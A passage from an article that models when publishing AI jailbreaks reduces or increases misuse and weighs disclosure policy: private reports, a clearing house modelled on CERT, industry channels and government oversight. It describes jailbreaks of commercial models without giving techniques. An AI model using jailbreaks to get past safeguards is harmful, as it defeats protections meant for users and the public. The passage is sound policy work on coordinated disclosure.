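| 10% | 400 fewer | 500 more | 2,500 more |
| 50% | 2,400 fewer | 1,500 fewer | 500 more |

In this model, publication reduces misuse only if the share of attackers who already know about the flaw is larger than the time to fix it after publication divided by the time to fix it without publication. If the fix would take 50 weeks without publication, more than 2% of attackers must already know when publication shortens it to one week (1 ÷ 50), more than 20% when it shortens it to ten weeks, and more than 60% when it shortens it to 30 weeks.

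Anthropic restored Fable with a new classifier 19 days after the suspension. At that speed, publishing the jailbreak would reduce misuse if more than about 5% of attackers already knew it. A company can measure how quickly it fixes jailbreaks, but nobody knows what share of attackers already know a particular method. For a fast company, that share determines whether publication would reduce misuse. For a company that takes most of a year to fix a jailbreak, publication would increase misuse unless most attackers already knew the method.

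Changing the other assumptions can also reverse the result:

- **Few attackers see the publication.** If 10% already know, the fix takes ten weeks and only a fifth of the others learn the method, publication adds 180 cases and prevents 400. Misuse falls by 220 cases instead of rising by 500.
- **The fix is incomplete.** If 10% already know and the company takes one week to release a fix that stops only 80% of misuse, the 100 people who now know the method still cause 20 cases a week. Over the 50 weeks there are 1,080 cases, compared with 500 if nobody had published.
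- **Attackers have a good substitute.** If another model would help them just as much, the jailbreak adds no harm whether or not anyone publishes it. This is essentially what Anthropic argued about Amazon's bypass.

Companies' best argument for keeping a jailbreak secret after they have responded to it is that the fix is incomplete. But this argument applies mainly to details that people could adapt into a new attack. Attackers would learn much less from a general statement that a model had a serious weakness.

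The same model applies to the choice between immediate publication and a private report. Suppose 10% of attackers already know the jailbreak and the company would fix it one week after publication. Immediate publication leads to 100 cases of misuse, while a private report leads to ten for each week the company takes to fix it, so the private report is better if the fix takes less than ten weeks. If half of attackers already know the jailbreak, the limit falls to two weeks. A researcher can therefore reasonably give a company longer to fix an obscure jailbreak than one that is already circulating.

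### Papers that give defenders little to fix

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that companies learn something they can use from publication. If the critique on ICLR Blogposts is right, they learn nothing useful from most jailbreak papers, because these papers only refine known attacks.

The author thinks researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. A worthwhile paper would defeat a defence that its developers claim is robust, or examine a new kind of system, such as one that handles images as well as text. Such papers would be more likely to help defenders fix something important, but attackers could also learn more from them than from another role-play jailbreak.

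The author also warns that as AI systems become more closed, outsiders have more trouble judging whether those systems' defences are improving. Published tests can help if they show how well a defence held up, and not just that someone found another way round it.

### Would a clearing house help?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to narrow their confidentiality agreements now. Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay. They could also tell governments and any other company whose model was affected.

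For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house that would check researchers' identities, accept their reports all year round and grade each jailbreak by a common standard. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, then give the companies a limited period to fix it. Afterwards it would pay the researcher a reward funded by the companies, help them publish and release statistics on how quickly the companies had acted.

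Software security has had a similar system since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began passing reports of flaws to the companies affected. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose whether to cooperate.

A clearing house would be most useful for jailbreaks that work on several companies' models. Without one, a researcher might report a jailbreak to a single company, wait for its fix and publish, without knowing that other models were still vulnerable. However, waiting for the slowest company could delay publication for a long time. A fixed deadline would prevent this, but people might then use the jailbreak against companies that had missed it. The clearing house's collection of working jailbreaks would also attract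 thieves.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share information about threats through a private channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want them to regularly share jailbreaks there and to disclose how much they do so. But SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers aren't members, so the channel leaves out some of the companies whose models attackers could switch to.

Under CNAS's proposal, the government would receive reports and authorise public disclosure. It could require companies to respond quickly and could compare models from different companies, which nobody did before the Fable suspension. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so it might sometimes prefer to keep a useful jailbreak secret. An independent clearing house would have less reason to do that, but it couldn't force a company to fix anything.
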